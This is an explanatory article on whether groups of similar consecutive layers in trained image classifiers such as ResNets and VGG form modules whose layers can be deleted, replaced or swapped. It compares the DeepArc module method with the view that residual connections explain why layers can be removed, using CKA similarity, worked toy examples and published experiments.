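# Dividing deep neural networks into modules of layers, and whether the layers inside a module are interchangeable

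## Layers, modules and the meanings of "interchangeable"

A deep neural network is a function built from many simpler functions, called layers, that run one after another. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a probability for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Some classifiers have about ten layers and others have more than a hundred, and in the deeper ones neighbouring layers often produce very similar results. Some researchers therefore divide a trained network into groups of similar consecutive layers, which they call modules, and argue that an engineer can remove or exchange layers inside a module without harm. Others attribute this tolerance to how the layers are connected, or to the extra training that often follows the change. Still others doubt that the real modules are groups of consecutive layers.

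### From pixels to probabilities

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. Each filter thus produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A function called ReLU then sets every negative value to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps. The final layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled images. The values a layer produces for a set of inputs are its representation of those inputs.

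VGG, named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, is one of the simplest deep network designs. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) stacked 8 to 16 convolutional layers, nearly all with 3×3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Small filters made this depth practical because they need fewer weights. Three 3×3 layers in a row cover a 7×7 window with 27C² weights, where C is the number of feature maps, while a single 7×7 layer needs 49C². Five pooling steps each halve the height and width of the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 window. *Blocks, Bottlenecks, and Branches*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, traces the sizes through the 11-layer version: a 224×224 image becomes 64 maps of 112×112, then 128 of 56×56, 256 of 28×28, 512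 of 14×14 and finally 512 of 7×7. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

Adding more layers to plain networks eventually stopped helping. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The deeper network had an error of 28.5 per cent, against 27.9 for the other. Its error on the training images was higher too, so overfitting could not be the cause. Their remedy was the residual connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. In the resulting networks, called ResNets, a few convolutional layers wrapped by one such connection form a building block. The block turns its input h into h + f(h), where f stands for the wrapped layers. (The original design applies one more ReLU after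 the addition.) If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push f towards zero. Residual connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 per cent. He and colleagues also measured the size of the layers' responses on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The responses were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller still in deeper ResNets, so a single block in a very deep ResNet makes only a slight correction to the signal.

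The addition h + f(h) works only if h and f(h) have the same dimensions. Designers therefore change the dimensions at just a few points, where the residual connection has to pad its signal with zeros or pass it through a linear projection. The blocks between two such points form a stage. Designers set the number of stages and the blocks in each before training. ResNet-50 has four stages, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks on feature maps of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. ResNet-101 differs only in the third stage, which has 23 blocks. The 110-layer version for CIFAR-10 has three stages of 18 blocks each.

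Stages also limit which experiments are possible. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that only layers with matching dimensions can be swapped, so reshuffling has to stay within a stage. They also propose that all the blocks in a stage refine the same set of features, and that a new level of representation begins only at the next stage. This is a hypothesis about what training produces and doesn't follow from the definition of a stage, which concerns only sizes. Experiments on residual networks usually delete or move a whole building block at a time, and the literature often calls that block a layer as well.

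### Modules found in a trained network

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, find no universally agreed definition of modularity across the fields that use the term, but the definitions share the idea that a thing can be broken down into parts. The parts need not be consecutive layers. For example, some of the surveyed work splits a classifier into one part per class. Engineers want modules because a part with a known function is easier to understand, and because they can repair a fault confined to one part without changing the rest of the network. They also want smaller and faster networks, and a module full of near-duplicate layers is an obvious place to remove some.

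A semantic module is a group of consecutive layers in a trained network whose representations are similar by some chosen measure. Nobody can read it off the design, as one can a stage, because finding it takes the trained weights, a set of inputs and the measure. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let the matrix X hold one layer's representation, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron (each single value that the layer outputs). Let Y hold another layer's representation of the same inputs; it may have a different number of columns. Subtract from every column its own mean. Linear CKA is then

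CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

The numerator is equal to a comparison of inputs with inputs, although it looks like a comparison of neurons with neurons. XXᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j measures how similar inputs i and j are in the first layer, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second layer. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables and counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind. A score of 1 means that both layers have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and a score of 0 means that the two patterns have nothing in common.

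Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same positive number, rotating them or reordering the neurons does not change CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same value for any two full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, which makes such an index useless for wide layers. They also trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network from different random starting weights and, for each layer, looked up the most similar layer in another copy. With linear CKA, it was the layer at the same position 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and at most 15.1 per cent for the older indexes based on canonical correlation. So CKA is good at identifying where in a network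 a representation comes from, but this experiment did not test whether two layers with a high score could replace each other.

Scoring the similarity of every pair of layers in a network gives a square heatmap, on which a group of similar consecutive layers appears as a bright square along the diagonal. In a 62-layer ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues found layers of the same stage more similar to each other than to layers of other stages. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths and found that the larger ones develop one long run of layers with almost the same representation, mostly within the last two stages. The run's exact size and position varied when the same design was trained again, so they are not determined by the stages alone, which the designer fixes in advance. The run also appeared in narrower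 networks when they were trained on less data, and in networks without residual connections.

ResNet-110 shows the difference clearly. *DeepArc* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example for its method of dividing networks into semantic modules. The project page lists the top three modules as 4 to 8, 25 to 36 and 38 to 50. If those numbers count building blocks from one, the stage boundaries fall after blocks 18 and 36, so each module lies inside a single stage without filling it. Together, the three modules cover 30 of the 54 blocks.

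### Four changes and three things that may survive them

Researchers test whether a layer is dispensable by changing the network and observing the effect. Deletion removes a layer and passes its input straight to the next one. In a residual network, this amounts to setting f to zero, so h passes through unchanged. In VGG, the next layer receives a representation that has passed through one fewer layer than it did in training.

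Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with another's, so one computation disappears and another runs twice. Writing layer A over layer B produces a different network from writing B over A. Interchange swaps the positions of two layers, so both still run, but in the opposite order. A given pair can be swapped in only one way. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) applies both tests to transformers, the architecture of current language models, and defines a separate formal distance for each test. The blocks in a transformer all share one shape. Replacement tests whether one layer can substitute for another in its position, while interchange tests whether the two layers roughly commute, meaning that running them in either order gives nearly the same result. Garcia writes that calling two layers equivalent is "incomplete without stating *how* equivalence is tested".

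Retraining is any further training after layers are deleted, replaced or interchanged, even a short round of fine-tuning. It changes how to interpret a good result. A network that still works immediately after losing a layer did not need that layer, but if it works only after retraining, the remaining layers may have taken over its function.

A claim that layers are interchangeable must also specify what stays the same after the change. Most papers look first at predictions. The strictest standard requires the same probabilities on every input, a weaker one requires the same predicted class, and the weakest requires only the same overall accuracy. Accuracy can stay the same when a network gets some images wrong that it used to get right, if it also corrects as many earlier mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern across separately trained networks. On ImageNet, wide and deep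 ResNets with similar overall accuracy made systematically different mistakes, with the wide ones doing slightly better on scenes and the deep ones on consumer goods.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. It depends on how far each input lies from the point where the predicted class changes, which accuracy on ordinary images does not measure.

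Internal meaning is the vaguest of the three, and researchers measure it in two ways. For linear separability, they freeze the network, train a linear classifier on a single layer's representation, and record how well it tells the classes apart. For representation similarity, they typically compute CKA between the layer before the change and the same layer after it. The two measures agreed when Kornblith and colleagues built a convolutional network with each layer repeated eight times. The accuracy of the linear classifiers stopped rising less than halfway up, and more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer by CKA. But the measures can disagree, because separability depends only on the boundaries between classes, while CKA depends on the similarity between every pair of inputs.

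### A network with two layers and one number

A toy network shows how these standards can give different results. Its state is a single number h, which is also the logit margin between two classes (the first class's logit minus the second's). The network predicts the first class whenever h is positive, and the probability of that class is 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ). For one input, h starts at 1. Layer A multiplies the state by 1.1 and layer B multiplies it by 1.2. Written as building blocks, A adds 0.1h to its input and B adds 0.2h.

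| Network | Layers that run | Final margin | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, then B | 1.32 | 0.789 |
| Interchange | B, then A | 1.32 | 0.789 |
| Replacement of B by A | A, then A | 1.21 | 0.770 |
| Deletion of B | A | 1.10 | 0.750 |

The predicted class is the same in every row, and would be for any other input, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. CKA doesn't detect the changes either. Over any set of differing inputs, each layer's representation is the same column of numbers times a constant, which CKA disregards, so the score between any two layers is exactly 1. Yet deletion lowers the probability by almost four percentage points and replacement by almost two. Only the interchange leaves the output unchanged. Replacing A with B instead gives a margin of 1.44 and raises the probability to 0.808. After B is deleted, retraining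 could restore every output by raising A's multiplier from 1.1 to 1.32, and the outputs would then not show that B had contributed to the original network.

If B adds 1 instead of multiplying, the order matters. At h = 1, the original order gives 1.1 + 1 = 2.1, while B followed by A gives 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. CKA is still 1, since subtracting the mean removes the added constant. A new linear classifier trained on either layer would do equally well, because it can set its own threshold. By both measures, internal meaning is intact. Interchanging the layers doesn't change the predicted class at h = 1, but it does at h = −0.95, where the result is −0.045 in the original order and +0.055 in the new one.

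Deleting B makes the network less robust at h = 1, even though the prediction there doesn't change. In the original order, the predicted class flips when h falls below about −0.91, so an attacker who starts from h = 1 has to move the input by about 1.91. With B deleted, the class flips at zero, so a move of 1 is enough.

Calling layers "interchangeable" is therefore meaningful only if we specify the change and the property it preserves. In the multiplying network, swapping A and B leaves the predicted probabilities identical, which is the strictest test of predictions, while replacing B with a copy of A preserves only the predicted class.

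## The view that similar consecutive layers form modules whose contents can change

A programmer can rewrite a software module without changing the rest of the program, as long as the module still returns the same results. A trained neural network has no such ready-made modules, and an engineer who wants to shrink it or correct its mistakes often has to retrain all of it. Ren, Lin and colleagues propose in *DeepArc* (International Conference on Software Engineering, 2023) to find modules in the network after training and then confine the changes to a few of them.

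Ren and colleagues argue that if several consecutive layers have nearly the same representation, they extract nearly the same information from the inputs, and the later ones add little that the rest of the network needs. An engineer should then be able to remove or add layers in such a run without changing how the network as a whole behaves. They treat a long run of near-duplicates as an "architectural bad smell", a software engineering term for a design feature that suggests something is wrong. They also claim that changes inside modules preserve the network's accuracy, its fit to the data, its robustness and the linear separability of its representations.

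### Cutting the network where similarity drops

The method begins with a trained network and a set of inputs, and scores the similarity of every pair of layers. The 54 building blocks of a ResNet-110, for example, give 1,431 pairs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NeuSemSlice*, re-implemented the method to compare it with one of their own, and they write the score for layers i and j as

sim(i, j) = (Mᵢ · Mⱼ) / (‖Mᵢ‖ ‖Mⱼ‖)

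Here Mᵢ is the matrix of dot products between inputs at layer i, like XXᵀ in the definition of CKA, and Mᵢ · Mⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Zhou and colleagues call this score CKA, but their formula omits one step of CKA, which is to subtract each neuron's mean first. The omission could matter a good deal, because ReLU activations are never negative, so their dot products are never negative either. Suppose one single-neuron layer outputs 10, 11 and 12 for three inputs, and another outputs 11, 12 and 10. They score 0.984 without the subtraction and 0.25 with it. The code may well subtract the means even though the printed formula does not, but a threshold on the score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the code does so.

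The algorithm in *DeepArc* forms modules using only the table of scores and a threshold that the user chooses. It starts a module with layer 1, then considers the remaining layers in order. If adding the next layer would keep the module's internal similarity at or above the threshold, the algorithm adds it. Otherwise, it closes the module and starts a new one with that layer. After one pass, every layer belongs to exactly one module, and some modules contain only one layer.

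The table gives scores for pairs of layers, so "internal similarity" needs a definition for a module of three or more layers. Neither the abstract nor the project page of *DeepArc* defines it. It could be the lowest score of any pair in the module, or the average over all pairs. For example, a network of five layers might have sim(1,2) = 0.95, sim(2,3) = 0.92, sim(1,3) = 0.85, sim(3,4) = 0.60 and sim(4,5) = 0.96, with layer 4 scoring no higher than 0.60 with layers 1 and 2.

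| Internal similarity | Threshold | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest pair | 0.9 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} |
| Lowest pair | 0.8 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} |
| Average pair | 0.9 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} |
| Average pair | 0.8 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} |

If the lowest pairwise score must reach a threshold of 0.9, the score of 0.85 between layers 1 and 3 keeps layer 3 out of the first module. If the threshold applies to the average instead, layer 3 narrowly qualifies because the three scores average 0.907. Layer 4 stays out in every case, since including it would lower the average to at most 0.753.

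The average rule also becomes easier to satisfy as a module grows, so a long module can end with a layer that is noticeably different from the others. If a module has m layers with identical representations and the next layer scores s with each of them, the average for the enlarged module is (m − 1 + 2s) / (m + 1). In the original work, Zhou and colleagues give a threshold of 0.99, which would put each of the five layers above in its own module. At that threshold, a module of 12 layers can add another layer if s is at least 0.935, whereas a rule based on the lowest pair would require s to be at least 0.99.

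The result can also depend on the direction of the scan. If we start from layer 5 and work backwards, using the lowest pair and a threshold of 0.9, the modules are {4, 5}, {2, 3} and {1}. Layer 2 now shares a module with layer 3 instead of layer 1. Both divisions meet the threshold, and both cut between layers 3 and 4, where the score falls to 0.60. An abrupt change in the representation therefore produces the same boundary in either direction. A gradual drift has no obvious place for a boundary, so the scan puts one where the accumulated difference becomes too large.

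### Removing layers from the end of a module

Another algorithm in *DeepArc* sets the order in which to remove or add layers. It goes through the modules from the input onwards, skips any module with a single layer, and lists the layers of each remaining module from last to first. For the modules {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}, the order is 2, 1, 5, 4, and layer 3 is left out because it has no near-duplicate. The order does not determine how many layers to remove. Following it to the end would delete every layer of every module with more than one layer, which the argument from similarity does not support.

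Deleting a module's layers from last to first has the advantage that the table already shows how similar the next layer's new input is to its old one. This is probably the best reason to expect that a module protects the rest of the network. If layer 3 is deleted, layer 4 receives the output of layer 2, which has a similarity of 0.92 to its original input. If layer 2 is deleted too, layer 4 receives the output of layer 1, and the similarity is 0.85. But if only layer 2 is deleted, layer 3 processes the output of layer 1, which it never did in training, and produces a representation that isn't in the table.

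If a module's internal similarity is defined as the lowest similarity between any two of its layers, removing layers from its end keeps the similarity between the module's new and original outputs at or above the threshold, provided that at least one layer remains. An average can meet the threshold even when some pairs of layers fall below it. Even the lowest-pair definition guarantees only a minimum CKA score, and the next layer may react to differences that CKA ignores, such as a change of scale.

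Removing a layer can also leave a mismatch between the number of values one layer outputs and the number the next accepts. According to Zhou and colleagues, the method then inserts a "sewing layer" to align the two. They tried this on a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, but the network did not become any smaller, because the sewing layer that replaced the 256-neuron layer had to turn 512 values into 256. That takes 512 × 256 weights, exactly as many as the deleted layer had. The new weights presumably get their values from training, so the method does more than delete layers when it uses a sewing layer.

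### Where the modules lie

The three largest modules that Ren and colleagues found in their ResNet-110 contain 5, 12 and 13 blocks. Keeping only the first block of each would remove 27 blocks, half of the network. The deeper modules are larger. The first takes up under a third of its stage, the second two thirds and the last nearly three quarters.

The method also divides a ResNet-101 that Ren's team trained to detect objects in VOC2007 photographs. Its 33 blocks include modules at 6 to 7, 19 to 30 and 32 to 33, and the team estimates that an engineer could benefit from modules in about 36 per cent of the layers. The stages of a ResNet-101 end after blocks 3, 7, 30 and 33. With blocks counted from one, all three modules end where a stage ends, as does the module at 25 to 36 in the ResNet-110. None of the six modules crosses a stage boundary.

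The designer's choices explain some of the module boundaries, because similarity drops where the feature maps change size, and the scan ends the module there. Those choices don't explain why a module begins at block 19 of the ResNet-101, in the middle of a stage that runs from block 8 to block 30, or why the first stage of the ResNet-110 contains such a short module. In those places the modules depend on what the network learned, as the theory of semantic modules requires.

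To study what influences the modules, Ren's team trained 1,250 ResNets on CIFAR-10, ten for each combination of five depths (14, 44, 86, 110 and 152 layers), five amounts of data (6,000, 14,000, 30,000, 46,000 and 60,000 images) and five tasks (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 classes). They then fitted a straight line to measures of modularity for one variable at a time, and plotted the position and size of the modules against the stage boundaries. Because every depth occurs equally often with every amount of data and every number of classes, a trend with depth can't come from deeper networks having had more data. The ten repetitions are also useful because Nguyen and colleagues saw the position of similar layers shift when they retrained the same design.

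However, depth limits the size of modules regardless of training. If these networks follow He and colleagues' design for CIFAR-10, each stage has 2 blocks in the 14-layer version and 25 in the 152-layer version. These are also the largest possible module sizes if modules stay within stages. A measure that gives larger modules higher scores would rise with depth for that reason alone.

The number of classes is also hard to vary independently of the amount of data. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images of each class, so two classes supply only 12,000 different images, and four of the five dataset sizes require more. Either the team repeated or altered images, or they merged the ten classes into two groups. Merging would make the two-class training images as varied as the ten-class ones, but repetition would not, so an effect of the number of classes would need a different interpretation in each case.

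Zhou and colleagues interpret the original work as evidence that modules of layers are most useful when a network is much larger than its dataset requires, and their own measurements support this. In AlexNet, an older and shallower image classifier, no two layers scored above 0.95 on CIFAR-10. In a VGG-19 trained on ten classes of ImageNet, the highest score was 0.97. With the threshold at 0.99, neither network had any redundant layers. The view is therefore strongest for very deep networks on modest tasks, and it does not imply that every network contains modules worth changing.

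### What happens when the contents change

Ren's team tested the properties of modules on 90 networks. They trained a ResNet-110, a Wide-ResNet-38 (a shallower residual network with more feature maps in each layer) and a VGG-19 ten times on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). *DeepArc* concludes from these tests that its modules preserve fitting, robustness and linear separability.

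The choice of networks may make this a strong test. VGG-19 has no residual connections, so if layers inside its modules are dispensable, the reason must lie in the representations or in later training. CIFAR-10 is the most demanding of the three datasets. Digits, by contrast, are so easy to classify that a 110-layer network has far more depth than it needs, and many different subsets of its layers might be enough.

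The conclusion also depends on whether the team retrained the networks after each change, because retraining could have let the remaining layers compensate for the deleted ones. The *DeepArc* project page says the 90 networks were originally trained for 300 passes through the data, but it doesn't describe any training after the changes.

Zhou and colleagues deleted the redundant layers of their networks and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, apparently without retraining, since they describe none. They report that removing 10.68 per cent of ResNet-101 left it with an accuracy of 84.77 per cent. VGG-16 lost 32.06 per cent of its parameters and its accuracy fell to 14.84 per cent, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10 per cent. The ResNet-101 result also compares poorly with that of a conventional method that prunes individual weights, which removed 14.26 per cent of the same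 network and left its accuracy at 95.66 per cent, although methods of that kind usually retrain between rounds of pruning.

These results don't refute the claim about the 90 networks, because Zhou and colleagues removed all the redundant layers together, while Ren's ordering lets an engineer remove them one at a time and stop early. But the collapse of VGG-16 shows that accuracy can fall sharply even when similarity is above 0.99. The network with residual connections fared much better, which suggests that it may tolerate the loss of layers because of those connections rather than because of the modules.

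Only a control can separate the two explanations. It would compare a change inside a module with an equally large change elsewhere, either across a module boundary or in a randomly chosen group of layers. Suppose deleting four blocks from a module lowers accuracy by one point. The module is useful for locating dispensable blocks if deleting four random blocks lowers accuracy by twenty points, but not if the random deletion also lowers it by one. Neither the abstract nor the project page of *DeepArc* mentions such a comparison.

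The random groups would have to be chosen carefully. In the third stage of the ResNet-110, the module at blocks 38 to 50 covers 13 of 18 blocks. Any other run of 13 consecutive blocks in that stage shares at least nine blocks with it, so the two would behave alike whether or not the layers form modules. Removing fewer blocks makes the comparison fairer. One could compare the damage from removing blocks 51 to 54, which are outside the module, with the damage from removing blocks 47 to 50, the last four inside it. In the second stage, one could make the same comparison between blocks 19 to 24 and blocks 31 to 36.

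The experiment should also account for position, because blocks early in a stage may function differently from later ones, and the pairs just mentioned don't remove that difference. Averaging over many random groups from the same stage would help, as would using all ten trained copies of a network, each with its own modules. The two altered networks in each comparison should receive the same amount of retraining, preferably none at first. The experiment can use the modules that the scan already produces, so it needs no new method.

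### Compression, adversarial images and repair

*DeepArc* emphasises its practical results, and reports that modularising a network improved the runtime efficiency of existing compression techniques by 14.8 per cent. This figure measures the efficiency of the compression process, not the size or speed of the compressed network. An improvement is plausible because the compression technique starts with a network from which the most obvious redundancy has already been removed. Zhou and colleagues used the same experimental set-up for their own method, which selects neurons instead of layers, and found that the average number of compression rounds fell from 8.67 to 7.50.

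For the other practical tasks, Ren's team retrained only part of the network and compared the results with ordinary retraining. One task was to correct the network on 1,000 adversarial images, which the team made with four standard attacks (DeepFool, C&W, FGSM and PGD). Another was to repair networks that the team had damaged by overwriting weights with random values until training accuracy dropped by 10, 30 or 50 per cent. They made three damaged copies for every combination of architecture, dataset and drop. On average, the modular approach trained less than 20 per cent of the neurons, took 32.85 per cent less time than ordinary retraining and reached similar accuracy.

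The time unsurprisingly fell by a smaller fraction than the number of trained neurons, because each image still has to pass through every layer and the error signal has to travel back to the earliest layer being trained. The time saved is still useful to an engineer, but the result is more limited as evidence about modules, because training any fifth of the neurons might repair the network just as easily. Training a random fifth would be the natural control, for the same reason as in the deletion experiments.

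Zhou and colleagues ran something close to that control when they retrained a ResNet-101 on images altered with FGSM. Training the layers that Ren's method selects, which hold 56.26 per cent of the parameters, raised accuracy on those images to 100 per cent. Training the neurons with the highest contribution scores across the whole dataset raised it to only 90.40 per cent, though this selection held 90.56 per cent of the parameters. So the choice of what to train made a difference. With PGD, a stronger attack, selecting by layers had a smaller advantage (95.30 against 92.90 per cent), and retraining everything did better than both.

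In the same comparison, the layers selected by Ren's method held between 56 and 99 per cent of the parameters across six combinations of network and dataset, with an average of 78 per cent. These figures don't contradict the original "less than 20 per cent", because that figure counted neurons rather than parameters and most of these networks are shallower than Ren's. They do suggest that the method selects a small part of a network only when many of the layers are similar. The 99 per cent figure came from AlexNet, which has few similar layers.

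Learning a fixed set of adversarial images also does not make a network robust. When Zhou and colleagues attacked the retrained networks again with PGD, the ResNet-101 retrained by layers classified 4.20 per cent of the new images correctly, and the VGG-16 retrained the same way classified none correctly. Full retraining did hardly better, with 0.90 and 2.90 per cent respectively.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each, trained networks on one task, and then trained only the redundant layers on the other. If those layers hardly mattered to the original task, changing them should have left accuracy on it high. Instead, it fell from 96.90 to 46.68 per cent in ResNet-101 and from 92.52 to 20.44 per cent in VGG-16. Neither network classified any image of the new task correctly.

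This is a harsher test than Ren and colleagues had in mind. Training only on new classes pushes a network to stop predicting the old ones, and when Zhou and colleagues retrained the whole ResNet-101 this way, its accuracy on the original task dropped to zero. Freezing the other layers therefore preserved some of that accuracy. Changing a layer's weights can badly harm a network even if deleting that layer would do little harm, because removing a layer from the end of a module gives the next module a representation similar to the original one, whereas training on a new task can change the module's output in any way.

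## The view that residual connections, not modules, make layers dispensable

Residual connections could explain why removing near-duplicate layers hurt Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-101 so much less than their VGG-16. Each residual block adds f(h) to its input h, so if f(h) is small, deleting the block still leaves the next one with most of what it would have received. On this view, nearly any block in a deep residual network is dispensable, whether or not it belongs to a module, while hardly any layer is dispensable in a network without residual connections.

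### Deleting and reordering blocks

The main experiment behind this view is in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). Veit, Wilber and Belongie trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then deleted one block at a time and measured the error without retraining. Their blocks follow a later design than the original ResNet, with the ReLU inside f, so deleting a block passes on exactly h.

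For most blocks, deletion made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which halve the height and width of the feature maps and so begin a new stage. Deleting one of these raised the error modestly, even though the projection that carries the signal past the block stayed in place. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks gave similar results on ImageNet, although the downsampling blocks mattered more there.

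For comparison, Veit and colleagues trained a 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, giving every layer 128 feature maps so that they could remove any layer. Deleting any single layer reduced the network to chance, with an error that Greff and colleagues put at around 90 per cent.

The two networks also differ in depth, so deleting one layer from the 15-layer VGG removes a much larger share of the network than deleting one block from the 54-block residual network. Supporters of semantic modules expect only near-duplicate layers to be dispensable. The VGG may have had none, and Veit and colleagues didn't measure how similar its layers were, so its collapse doesn't refute that view. Supporters have more trouble explaining the collapse of Zhou and colleagues' VGG-16, because its deleted layers were near-duplicates.

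The ResNet result also poses a difficulty for the module view, because deleting almost any single block has no noticeable effect. Only deleting several blocks at once could distinguish a module from the rest of its stage.

Veit and colleagues deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, reaching around 20 per cent after ten. That is more than triple the intact network's error of 6.10 per cent, though they describe it as a slight drop in performance. After 20 deletions the damage was severe.

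They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks from the same stage, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. The error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit and colleagues explain their results by counting the routes that a signal can take through the network. Three blocks with input y₀ compute

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

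y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

In a network of three residual blocks, the signal can pass through each block's function f or skip it, which makes 2³ = 8 paths. One path skips all three blocks, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Deleting the middle block removes the four paths that use f₂. The remaining four use no block, f₁ alone, f₃ alone, or f₁ followed by f₃. Each deletion halves the number of paths, so deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand. A three-layer VGG network has only one path, f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), and deleting any layer breaks it.

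Veit and colleagues therefore compare a ResNet to an ensemble, a group of models that produce a joint answer. The ResNet's error rose gradually as it lost paths, as an ensemble's does when it loses members.

However, the number of paths doesn't show how much each path contributes. In the toy network where block A adds 0.1h and block B adds 0.2h, an input of 1 produces 1.32, and the four paths contribute 1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.02. Deleting B removes half of the paths but only 0.22 of the output, a sixth of the total. So deleting a block has little effect mainly because f(h) is small, as He and colleagues had measured in deep ResNets, and not because many paths remain. The output also splits into a separate term for each path only because A and B are linear. With a ReLU inside the blocks, f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) generally differs from f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)).

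Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, with C(54, k) of the 2⁵⁴ paths through 54 blocks passing through exactly k of them. The average length is 27, and more than 95 per cent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But training relies mostly on shorter paths. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that travels back from the output during training and determines how each weight should change. They sampled paths of every length in a trained network, taking 1,000 measurements per length, and found that the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. They then multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

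They then trained a new network with only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random, active in each batch of images, so no path longer than 23 blocks was trained. Its error was 5.96 per cent, which was not statistically different from the ordinary network's 6.10 per cent. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training. The finished network may still use them, since a path can affect the output without having carried much gradient.

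Deletion mostly destroys long paths. If d blocks are deleted from 54, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is C(54 − d, x) / C(54, x), which gives these percentages:

| Blocks on the path | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.7 | 34.3 | 8.8 |
| 11 | 79.6 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| 17 | 68.5 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 27 | 50.0 | 0.04 | less than 0.001 |

Veit and colleagues argue that the network tolerates ten deletions because many paths of 5 to 17 blocks remain. Many do remain, but the table shows that they are a small fraction of the original number, except for the shortest paths in that range.

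### Refinement within a stage

Greff and colleagues objected in 2016 that the path account doesn't explain how a block can still function when its input lacks the output of earlier blocks. Their proposal that the blocks of a stage refine the same features offers an explanation. The first block makes a rough estimate of the features and the later ones improve it, so deleting a later block leaves the next one with a slightly worse estimate of the same features.

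They state the idea as a condition on averages. Let aₖ be the value of one feature after block k of a stage, and A the value towards which that feature converges. Then

E[aₖ − A] = 0

where E is the average over inputs. Each block's estimate may be wrong for a particular image, but it is right on average. Subtracting the condition for one block from the condition for the next shows that the correction each block adds must also average zero.

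To test the condition, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the first three stages the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, which has only three blocks, tended to underestimate the final values.

The zero average is weak evidence by itself. If a feature is +1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half, a block can reverse every sign and still make an average correction of zero. The shrinking spread rules out such cases, but it may be partly a result of how it is measured. If the stage's last output is used in place of the unknown A, the spread must reach zero at the last block, whatever the blocks do.

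Greff and colleagues reproduce a visualisation that illustrates this idea by following one filter through the three blocks of the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet. Of the nine image patches that activated the filter most after the first block, six were bright reflections and three were light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to the same kind of feature.

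In a follow-up, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give refinement a more precise meaning. They consider the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, as a function L of the representation. If each block's output f(h) is small, then

L(final h) ≈ L(h at block i) + the sum, from block i onwards, of f(h) · ∂L/∂h

The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a block reduces the loss when its output points at least partly in the opposite direction. The team measured the angle between the two and found that the output of every block pointed partly against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks. The alignment is loose, though. For the last block of a ResNet-110, the cosine was about −0.1, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

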